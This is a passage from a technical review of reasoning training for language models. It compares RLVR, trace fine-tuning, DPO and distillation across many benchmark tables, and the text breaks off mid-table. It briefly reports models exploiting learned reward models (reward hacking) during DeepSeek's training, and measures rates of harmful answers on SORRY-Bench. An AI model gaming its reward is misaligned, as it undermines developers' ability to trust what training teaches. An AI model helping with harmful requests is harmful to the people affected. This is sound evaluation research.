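The best protection against contamination is to test a model on problems that did not exist when it was trained. DeepSeek released R1 and its students in January 2025, and the AIME 2025 exams were held that February. In retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, R1's 7B student scored 39.0% on AIME 2025, while its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 8.7%. Leaked answers can't explain this gain of about nine questions out of 30. The result is strong evidence that trace fine-tuning improved the model's performance on unseen competition maths, although new questions can resemble old ones and the student also had room for much longer answers.

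The equivalent evidence for small RLVR models is weaker. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports testing Qwen2.5-7B on exams held after its release. After training with rewards for correct answers, the model averaged 6.5% on AIME 2026 and 1.7%, or half a question out of 30, on a 2025 contest run by Harvard and MIT. These tests are so hard for the model that a real improvement would barely change its scores.

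The strongest models have done far more than pass exams. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c > 0$, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results on the difficulty of other problems. OpenAI released a separate refutation with a machine-checked proof on October 26, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Claude can't have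 recalled its algorithm, since nobody had published one that fast by October 16.

Such results settle whether language models can do more than repeat what they have read, but they don't show how much the reasoning stage contributed, because a model's performance also depends on its size, its pretraining data, the rest of its tuning and the computing time it had for the problem. To isolate the reasoning stage's contribution, researchers would have to run the version of the model from before that stage on the same problem, with the same tools and computing time.

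## Effects outside maths and logic

Developers train reasoning on maths because a program can check the answers, but people mostly ask language models for advice, facts and drafts. Reasoning training can help or harm performance on those tasks, depending heavily on what else the training data contained. Some of the harm comes from writing a reasoning trace, and appears even when the model's weights are unchanged.

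### Transfer from maths

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on four maths tests and eight others. Four of the others also require reasoning: LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA (graduate science), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for health professionals). The other four mostly need a direct answer: IFEval (following instructions), MC-TACO (common sense about time), CoQA (questions about a passage) and HaluEval (spotting invented facts). They measured transfer as a model's average relative gain on a group of tests divided by its average relative gain on maths, multiplied by 100. A model that improves by 50% on maths and gets 10% worse on the direct-answer tests scores −20.

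All nine models fine-tuned on traces scored below zero on the direct-answer tests, from −3 to −166, while five of the six RL models scored above zero. This difference may not come from the training method alone, because every RL model started as a base model, while seven of the nine trace models started as chat models. Chat models have already learned to answer briefly and follow instructions, so they have more of those abilities to lose.

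Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained the first with GRPO on the final answers alone, the second to imitate correct traces from Qwen3-32B, and the third to imitate short solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off.

| Test | Base model | Traces | Short solutions | RL |
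|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL copy improved on all eight tests outside maths, but both imitating copies lost about 27 points on IFEval. Long traces therefore can't be the main cause of that loss. Imitating a narrow set of maths solutions seems to be enough to cause it.

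Some of these losses, which Huan and colleagues describe as forgetting, are probably formatting failures. HaluEval questions require a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should be right about half the time. The trace copy scored 2.3%, so it must usually have given no answer that the grading program could read. The same problem may exaggerate some gains, since the base model's 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions is also lower than guessing would normally give.

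Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a similar contrast with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 maths examples. RLVR raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9% and left GPQA at 43.4%. Fine-tuning on written solutions raised HumanEval only to 62.2% and cut GPQA to 10.1%, again far below the 25% expected from guessing. But the fine-tuned model also got worse at MATH-500, so this was a poor fine-tuning run and is weak evidence about good ones.

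### Why RL might disturb a model less

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces has to make likely some words that the student would almost never have written. RL trains on the model's own answers, which were already fairly likely, so it mostly changes how often the model does things it can already do.

Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's output probabilities had moved from the base model's. On IFEval, the KL divergence was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after fine-tuning on short solutions. They also asked the copies for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The base model would have ranked 14 tokens differently in the RL copy's response and 158 in the trace copy's. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a maths trace. The RL run had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the RL copy moved so little.

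The learning rate might explain the difference, since it was 50 times higher in fine-tuning than in RL, which by itself would move the weights further. A better test of whether training on a model's own text limits the change is to fine-tune a model on its own answers without any RL. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using its own correct maths solutions. The model's output probabilities barely changed when it saw each solution once. But when it saw the same few hundred solutions about eight times each, the original model's reasoning became about 10% less likely per token. Training on a model's own text can therefore change the model little even without RL, but repeating that text can undo this benefit.

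### Following instructions

Ettinger and colleagues tested Qwen's own chat model and a model distilled from R1, both built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. On IFBench, which measures whether answers meet constraints such as a word limit, the chat model scored 36.7% and the distilled model 23.8%. Their scores were closer on IFEval, which tests similar constraints, with 81.9% for the chat model and 78.7% for the distilled model. OpenThinker3-7B and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, scored only 51.7% and 42.5% on IFEval.

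Writing a trace doesn't have to cause this loss, and training can more than reverse it. The table shows scores for Olmo 3 Think 32B after each training stage, and for Qwen3 32B with its trace switched off and on. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. PopQA tests recall of little-known facts.

| Test | Olmo: traces | Olmo: DPO | Olmo: RLVR, 750 steps | Olmo: RLVR, 2,300 steps | Qwen3, trace off | Qwen3, trace on |
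|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 31.3 | 37.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 69.0 |

RLVR roughly doubled Olmo's IFBench score. About 30,000 of the 105,000 RLVR training prompts contained up to five constraints each, and the model earned the reward only if it met them all. IFBench tests the model on constraints that did not appear in training, so the model had learned something more general than a list of rules. But some of the training constraints came from IFBench's own training set, so the model had practised this kind of task.

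The Instruct version of Olmo trained on more such prompts (38,000) but gained only 3.4 points on IFBench from RLVR. Perhaps a reasoning trace helps by letting the model draft an answer and count its words before responding. This is only a guess, because the two runs also differed in other ways.

RLVR lowered Olmo's AlpacaEval score until the whole gain from DPO was gone. The last part of that fall, from 74.2 to 69.1, is about four times the standard deviation that Ettinger and colleagues measured between repeated runs. Their trials with the 7B model suggest a cause: RL on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, because a text can meet every constraint and still be a bad answer. Mixing in chat prompts scored by a judge model prevented this at 7B, but the 32B model's score fell even though it was trained on the same mixture.

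### Open-ended chat

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to write a reasoning trace before answering ordinary requests. No program can confirm that an answer such as a meal plan is correct, so they used a reward model to score the final answers. They call this RL with model-rewarded thinking, or RLMT. They first fine-tuned the models on example traces and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 6,000 prompts, then trained them with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts, mostly from real conversations.

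For each RLMT model, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts and answers, with the same reward model, but without reasoning traces. The traces added 3.3 points to the average of three chat tests when training began from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and 3.7 points from the Qwen2.5 7B base. They added 8.2 and 7.4 points, respectively, when training began from the chat versions of those models. So reasoning before answering can help with ordinary requests, provided the reward covers them. Reasoning models trained mainly on maths averaged 10 to 25 points below the RLMT models on chat and creative writing.

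The gains came with a loss on a general-knowledge test, where the model trained from the Qwen base scored 67.3% with traces and 72.8% without. The twins wrote less text, so the comparison isn't at equal computing time.

RLMT differs from RLVR in both its prompts and its reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each time. The AIME column averages the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

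| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat without reference answers improved MATH-500 scores almost exactly as much as RLVR on maths did. But models trained with RLVR on maths scored less than half as high on AlpacaEval as those trained on chat. A second judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores, but chat training still led RLVR by 21.9 to 8.9.

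This result counts against the idea that maths gains need a verifier. When Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500, they found that reasoning mistakes had fallen from 26.6% of answers to about 20% under either reward, which suggests that the base model learned more than how to present its answers. The result may not extend to long traces, because the models answered without a thinking mode and could write at most 3,072 tokens in training. Even in this setting, training with the verifier led to slightly higher scores on AIME.

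The order of training can also hurt chat performance. Running RLVR on maths after the chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, much as RLVR lowered it for the 32B Olmo models.

### Safety

The safety score that Lambert and colleagues used averages several tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Two of those tests also check whether it answers harmless ones. Tülu 3 8B scored 93.1 after instruction tuning, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, so most of the decline came before RLVR, the reasoning stage. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, the score rose during RLVR, from 65.3 to 68.8 in the first release and to 83.6 after the longer run.

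Labelled safety data doesn't explain this contrast, because neither model had any in its RLVR stage. Tülu 3's RLVR prompts were all maths problems or constrained instructions, so nothing in that stage rewarded a refusal. Olmo's safety prompts were in the earlier stages, about 86,000 of 2.25 million examples in trace fine-tuning and 12,000 of 200,000 in DPO, but its safety score rose most during RLVR. Some safety prompts may have got into Olmo's RLVR data unlabelled, because about 7,000 of its chat prompts came from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, which included safety prompts. The judge model that scored chat answers may also have given refusals higher scores.

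Training data can change a model's safety a great deal even when the training doesn't target safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B models that Ai2 had trained by RL directly from the base model, each on a different kind of prompt. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge how often each model gave real help with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

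| Training prompts | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0 |
| Constrained instructions | 10.3 |
| Mixture | 20.2 |
| Code | 25.7 |
| Maths | 35.1 |
| General chat | 55.7 |

The models share a starting point and a general method, but their rates differ by up to 45 points. Training on constraints gave the lowest rate, 10.3%, which may help explain why Olmo 3.1's safety score rose along with its IFBench score. However, this measure counts a useless answer as safe, so the model could reach that rate without having learned to refuse.

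The trace itself seems to make models less safe. Switching it on lowered Qwen3 32B's safety score by 12.6 points with the weights unchanged. Latif and colleagues ran the same comparison on four smaller Qwen3 models, and the share of harmful answers rose in all of them, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest increase, in the 8B model, could be due to chance. When they also counted harmful material in the trace, the increases were 5.2 to 13.4 points and clear at every size. Harmful material in the trace matters most for open models, whose users can read it.

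In the 7B Olmo family, the finished Think model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. Latif and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to reasoning, because the two models were trained on different data.

### Facts and calibration

DPO raised Olmo 3 Think's PopQA score by 3.9 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 6.1. Repeated runs of this test vary by less than 0.2 points, so the loss is too large to be noise. The 32B Instruct model also lost 3.5 points under RLVR. The Think model's score on MMLU, a broader multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects, instead rose from 85.2% after DPO to 86.4% after the longer RLVR run.

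Writing a trace can still help a model recall facts. Qwen3 32B scored 4.8 points higher on PopQA with its trace on, and traces raised PopQA scores in three of four matched pairs that Bhaskar and colleagues trained after fine-tuning. The largest gain was from 24.5% to 30.3%. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 36.4% before any of this training and 34.0% after RLMT, so the traces recovered only part of the accuracy lost in the extra training.

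PopQA doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A confident error and an admission of ignorance both score zero. The standard RLVR reward works the same way. If a model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so even a 1% guess pays. Taking off $a$ points for a wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when

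$$p - a(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

With $a = 1$, the model should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong. This holds only if the penalty falls on wrong answers alone. In *Logic-RL*, a wrong answer lost 1.5 points but an unreadable one lost 2, so guessing was still the better choice. This arithmetic is a reason to expect overconfidence after RLVR, but it doesn't measure how overconfident any released model has become.

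### When later tuning switches reasoning off

Developers often tune a reasoning model again, for example to change its style. Sheikh tested whether the model's reasoning survives this, using a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to a model's frozen weights. Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions, with the same number of updates for each. The first copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second trained on 4,480 solutions once each. The third trained on the first copy's problems just as often as the first did, but with a new solution every time. All three then solved about 95% of a set of MATH-500 problems and began every answer with a trace, while the base model had begun only 39% of its answers with one.

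After one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with the same adapters, the first copy dropped to 86.0%, while the other two stayed near 95%. Sheikh started every answer with the marker that opens a trace, so the first copy reasoned worse even when made to reason. The third copy had seen the same few problems as the first without dropping as far, so the damage must have come from repeating the same texts.

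A harsher test used fewer instructions and tripled the learning rate. Afterwards, the first copy scored 59.3%, and the other two scored about 95% when Sheikh opened the trace for them. But none of the models checked, including the original base model after the same tuning, still opened a trace on its own. A model can therefore keep the ability to reason but stop using it, which an ordinary benchmark would record as lost ability.

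The first copy's ability had not disappeared either, since five updates on new worked solutions closed 98% of the gap between the two copies. Twenty updates on general chat with traces and almost no maths did the same. The loss was also fairly easy to prevent. In the milder test, merging the adapter into the weights and training a new one avoided it. In the harsher test, replacing about 6% of each batch with the original solutions kept accuracy at 91.5%.

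The size of the loss varied almost fivefold between runs. Sheikh also did not test reasoning training that changes all of a model's weights, which is how s1 and LIMO were made. Developers who use adapters could catch both problems by testing the model again after its last round of tuning, with the reasoning trace forced in some tests and left free in others.

### Tokens and delay

During RLVR, Olmo 3 Think's responses averaged 14,628 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a response of that length takes almost five minutes, and one that reaches the 32,768-token limit takes about eleven. A direct answer of 300 tokens takes six seconds, and the user can start reading it immediately, whereas a reasoning model has to finish its trace before it starts its answer. Typical delays should be shorter, because the training prompts were harder than most everyday requests. But in Boizard and colleagues' tests,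 traces added the most computation on general multiple-choice questions, where they helped least.

Long answers also make training slower and use more computing power. In one of the main RL runs that Ettinger and colleagues describe, each step took about 1,000 seconds, but updating the weights took only 125 of them because the updates had to wait for the model to finish its answers. For the 32B model, 160 GPUs generated answers while 64 trained the model on them. Uneven answer lengths can also waste up to 54% of the computing time if each batch has to wait for the longest answer in the previous one. The team avoided this by starting a new answer whenever one finished.

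Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 Instruct because everyday chat often doesn't need the computation that Olmo 3 Think uses for its reasoning traces. At 32B, the final Think model answers 30.9% of PopQA questions correctly, and Instruct answers 25.0%. Someone looking up obscure facts would wait through a trace for every question to get about six more correct answers per hundred.

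## Whether reasoning training has to come after preference tuning

Reasoning training can come before preference tuning. DeepSeek trained one model to reason with no earlier tuning, and gave another most of its reasoning training before rewarding it for answers people might like. Ai2 puts preference tuning before RLVR, and its experiments support including it. But they compare models trained with and without it, so they don't show whether preference tuning would work equally well after RLVR.

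### Starting RLVR with and without DPO

Lambert and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered for Tülu 3 by running RLVR on GSM8K's training problems from both a DPO checkpoint and the weaker instruction-tuned checkpoint it was trained from. Both runs reached the same training reward, but at the same KL coefficient $\beta$, the instruction-tuned model moved further from its starting point.

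Some of that extra movement is unavoidable. To raise its average success rate from $p$ to $p'$, a model needs an average KL divergence from its start of at least

$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

The released Tülu 3 8B model scored 76.2% on GSM8K after instruction tuning and 84.3% after DPO. Reaching 90% would take a divergence of at least 0.063 from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, but at least 0.014 from the DPO checkpoint. Larger divergences tended to lower Tülu 3's scores on other tests, so starting closer to the goal has an advantage. Lambert and colleagues also found that starting from the stronger checkpoint usually gave better results on test questions, even though both starts reached the same training reward.

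Ettinger and colleagues ran a broader version of this test with the 7B Olmo 3 Think model. They applied 1,000 steps of RLVR to the checkpoint fine-tuned on traces and to the same checkpoint after DPO, choosing problems of suitable difficulty for each.

| Test | Trace fine-tuning | + DPO | + RLVR | + DPO, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
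| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

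The DPO checkpoint began 2.6 points ahead on average and finished 2.2 ahead. A third of the final lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest of Ai2's tests, and each score comes from a single run. The lead varied by task. On OMEGA, whose problems were in the RLVR data, the two models ended level, and on AIME 2025 the model without DPO nearly caught up. On AlpacaEval, which RLVR didn't improve, the DPO model kept its advantage throughout. RLVR could apparently make up for a missing DPO stage on the tasks it trained directly, but less well on others.

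The DPO checkpoint's pass@k on AIME was higher at every $k$ up to 32, so it could solve more problems at least occasionally. This was true even though its answers were less random, which one might expect to give RLVR less variety to learn from.

The last column has one more training stage than the column before it, so its higher average doesn't show whether RLVR has to come after DPO. To test that, the table would need another column, with RLVR first and DPO afterwards.

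### What the preference pairs taught

To make the pairs of strong and weak answers for Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues labelled Qwen3 32B's answer as better than that of Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters. They did not use anyone's preferences or check whether the answer was better.

The table gives the scores behind their finding that DPO on these pairs helped where more fine-tuning on the preferred answers did harm.

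| Test | Before | More fine-tuning | DPO on pairs | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 11.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 15.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 78.2 | 29.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 41.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 62.3 |
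| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 83.2 | 35.1 |

Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's traces lowered the score on all ten tests. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these traces were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. Qwen3 32B still scores 13 points higher than the model trained on its traces, so they can't have been weak in absolute terms.

The DPO loss helps to explain how a poor answer can make a good one useful again. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it is

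$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]\right).$$

Suppose both answers to the clips problem open with the same sentence restating the question. Making that sentence more likely adds the same amount to both logarithms, so the loss doesn't change. The loss depends only on the text after the answers diverge, for example when one halves 48 and the other doubles it. Ordinary fine-tuning would also train the model on the opening sentence and every other feature of the larger model's prose.

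Results from the Instruct models also suggest that contrast between the paired answers matters more than the judge's preferences. Ettinger and colleagues first updated an older method in which a GPT model ranks answers from several models. With a better judge and better answers, the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. Most of the new answers were good, so the pairs had little contrast. When the team included weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Pairing large-model answers with small-model answers gave 57.6 on its own, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

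A larger model's answers differ from a smaller model's in style as well as correctness, so these pairs probably taught some of both. The answers in a pair also tend to differ in length, so for the Instruct models the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat pairs. The resulting DPO checkpoint scored lower on AIME and MATH but ended up better after RLVR, so the highest-scoring checkpoint is not always the best one to start from. At 7B, RLVR allowed only about 8,000 tokens per answer, and the team thinks a more concise model could make better use of them.

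The Olmo 3 experiment is good evidence for putting a contrastive stage before RLVR. It provides much less evidence about tuning on human preferences, which might add little to reasoning or even hinder it.

### DeepSeek's order

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had neither instruction tuning nor preference tuning. DeepSeek's researchers applied GRPO directly to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, because they suspected human-written reasoning would limit what the model explored (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). They rewarded only correct answers and the required format, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them in large runs.

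R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. So at this scale, a model can learn to reason this way without first going through a preference stage or any fine-tuning on demonstrations. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was poor at writing and open-ended questions.

DeepSeek-R1 was the attempt to fix this, in four stages:

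1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand traces written in a readable, conversational style. The result was a development model called Dev1.
2. They trained Dev1 with RLVR, adding a reward for keeping to one language, to get Dev2.
3. They used the reinforcement-trained model to generate solutions, filtered them, and added general data such as writing tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the total at about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. Fine-tuning on these gave Dev3.
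4. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests together, scoring the general requests with reward models.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that stage 3 started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Dev3 inherited none of Dev2's weights. Dev3 learned from the earlier reinforcement learning only through the generated solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives scores for each model. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model as the judge, and CNMO is a Chinese high-school maths olympiad.

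| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

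The final stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, and AIME rose slightly. Preference training after reasoning training therefore doesn't have to damage reasoning, at least when the training data still includes reasoning problems. The chat gains may be overstated, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness reward using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Here too, most of the preferences came from a language model.

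R1-Zero still has the highest scores on GPQA and CNMO. Its lead on CNMO is more than nine points, so DeepSeek may have given up some reasoning ability to make answers readable. The language reward is one possible cause, since DeepSeek found in tests that it slightly lowered performance.

Other developers adopted the same order. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba followed R1's recipe for its larger Qwen3 models, also training on general preferences last. Even Ai2 puts reasoning before general tuning in one case. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct models on reasoning traces before teaching them to answer directly.

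### What developers gain from each order

When RLVR comes last, the final updates reward correct answers, however a judge would rate their style. This order helped the 405B Tülu 3 model, which lost maths ability during DPO and regained it during RLVR. But chat performance tends to suffer. For example, RLVR erased the AlpacaEval gain that the 32B Olmo 3 Think model had made during DPO.

Ending with preference tuning lets developers repair style and safety after reasoning training has disturbed them. They have to keep the preference tuning short, however, because a model can learn to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage because it had found that more steps could lead to such reward hacking.

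Skipping instruction and preference tuning keeps the model's answers varied, which suits GRPO. But this variety is of little use if the base model almost never succeeds or its output is unreadable.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested how early reinforcement learning can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints along the way. They then trained three copies of each checkpoint: one with RLVR, one on written solutions, and one on written solutions followed by RLVR.

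After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of what a common rule recommends for a model this size, RLVR raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RLVR alone matched the two-stage version. The earliest results depended on the random seed, though. According to the team's blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), they ran four seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best. Some of the others barely improved, even though their training rewards looked almost identical.

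On the harder MATH problems, RLVR alone improved the model, but less than training on written solutions did. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model raised the scores but did not increase the gain from RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining worked much better, and RLVR then matched training on one written solution per problem. The pretraining data seems to have mattered more than the model's size or its earlier tuning.

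Bansal and colleagues also argue that the loss of range seen in other RLVR studies comes from the fine-tuning that precedes RLVR. In their example, RLVR slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed fine-tuning on written solutions, but raised it when applied directly to the same starting checkpoint. However, 32 attempts is a low limit, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more than that to catch up with the RLVR-trained models.

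The pretraining text also makes starting RLVR early look easier than it usually would be. A fifth of the text was maths, and it included FLAN, a collection of instruction-tuning tasks, so even the early checkpoints had seen requests with answers. None of the copies had preference tuning, so the study tests whether RLVR needs demonstrations first.

The stages can run simultaneously. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues computed one update from RLVR and one from written solutions at every step, then applied their average. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem and preserved scores outside maths, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

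### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation is a newer way to prepare a model for RLVR. The student writes its own answer, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher model then scores every token. In a common version, the score is the log of the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. Suppose the student writes "half of 48 is 26", and it gave "26" a probability of 0.3 while the teacher gives it 0.001. The score is $\log(0.001/0.3) = -5.7$, which strongly discourages that token. If the student had written "24" with a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.98, the score would be $+0.49$. The student gets guidance on each token, as in trace fine-tuning, but the guidance addresses mistakes the student itself makes.

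Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, compared this with fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-14B. Before RLVR, the distilled and fine-tuned students had similar average scores on six maths tests and GPQA. After 260 steps of RLVR, the distilled students scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the fine-tuned ones between 33.4% and 36.8%. The fine-tuned students improved little after about step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving.

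When RLVR came before distillation instead of after it, the student's score fell during distillation from 38.5%, only 3.6 points below its teacher's, to 28.4%, even as its output probabilities kept getting closer to the teacher's. Distillation rewards resemblance to the teacher, so it can undo a better method that the student found for itself. This is the clearest case of order mattering, although it concerns distillation, not preference tuning.

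That 38.5% is also higher than the score of any student trained with fine-tuning followed by RLVR. The runs were not set up for this comparison and differed in their training data, but the result raises the possibility that fine-tuning was worse than no preparation here.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), which covers tasks such as acting in a simulated household, better-prepared checkpoints stayed ahead when all checkpoints received the same reinforcement learning. Their lead narrowed on some tasks and grew on others but never reversed. Together with the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 results, this suggests that starting from a stronger checkpoint is a sensible default. The concise Olmo model and the distilled students are reasons to test a candidate with a short RLVR run before choosing it.

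### Specialists merged into one model

By late 2026, the question of order was harder to pose because reasoning training no longer happened at a single point. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Lambert describes reasoning traces as a normal part of mid-training, where they overlap with the first fine-tuning stage, and doubts that a base model with hardly any step-by-step reasoning still exists, even inside the labs. An experiment like R1-Zero would therefore be difficult to repeat today on a model with no prior reasoning training.

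Developers have also started to train abilities in parallel. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another of Lambert's talks, traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers fine-tune a shared model, make several copies, and train each copy to specialize in one area with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then use on-policy distillation to train a single student model from all the specialists. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use this approach.

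A maths specialist can then train against a verifier while a chat specialist trains against a reward model, and neither has to come first. This avoids the damage one stage can do to the next, but the final model's quality now depends on the distillation. Acikgoz and colleagues found that using RLVR to raise a teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57% improved its student, but the student recovered only around 60% of the gap to the teacher. A larger teacher wasn't reliably better. Moving from an 8B to a 32B teacher lowered their 4B student's score from 32.7% to 29.3%.

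### How much computing power goes into reinforcement learning

Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models needed for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
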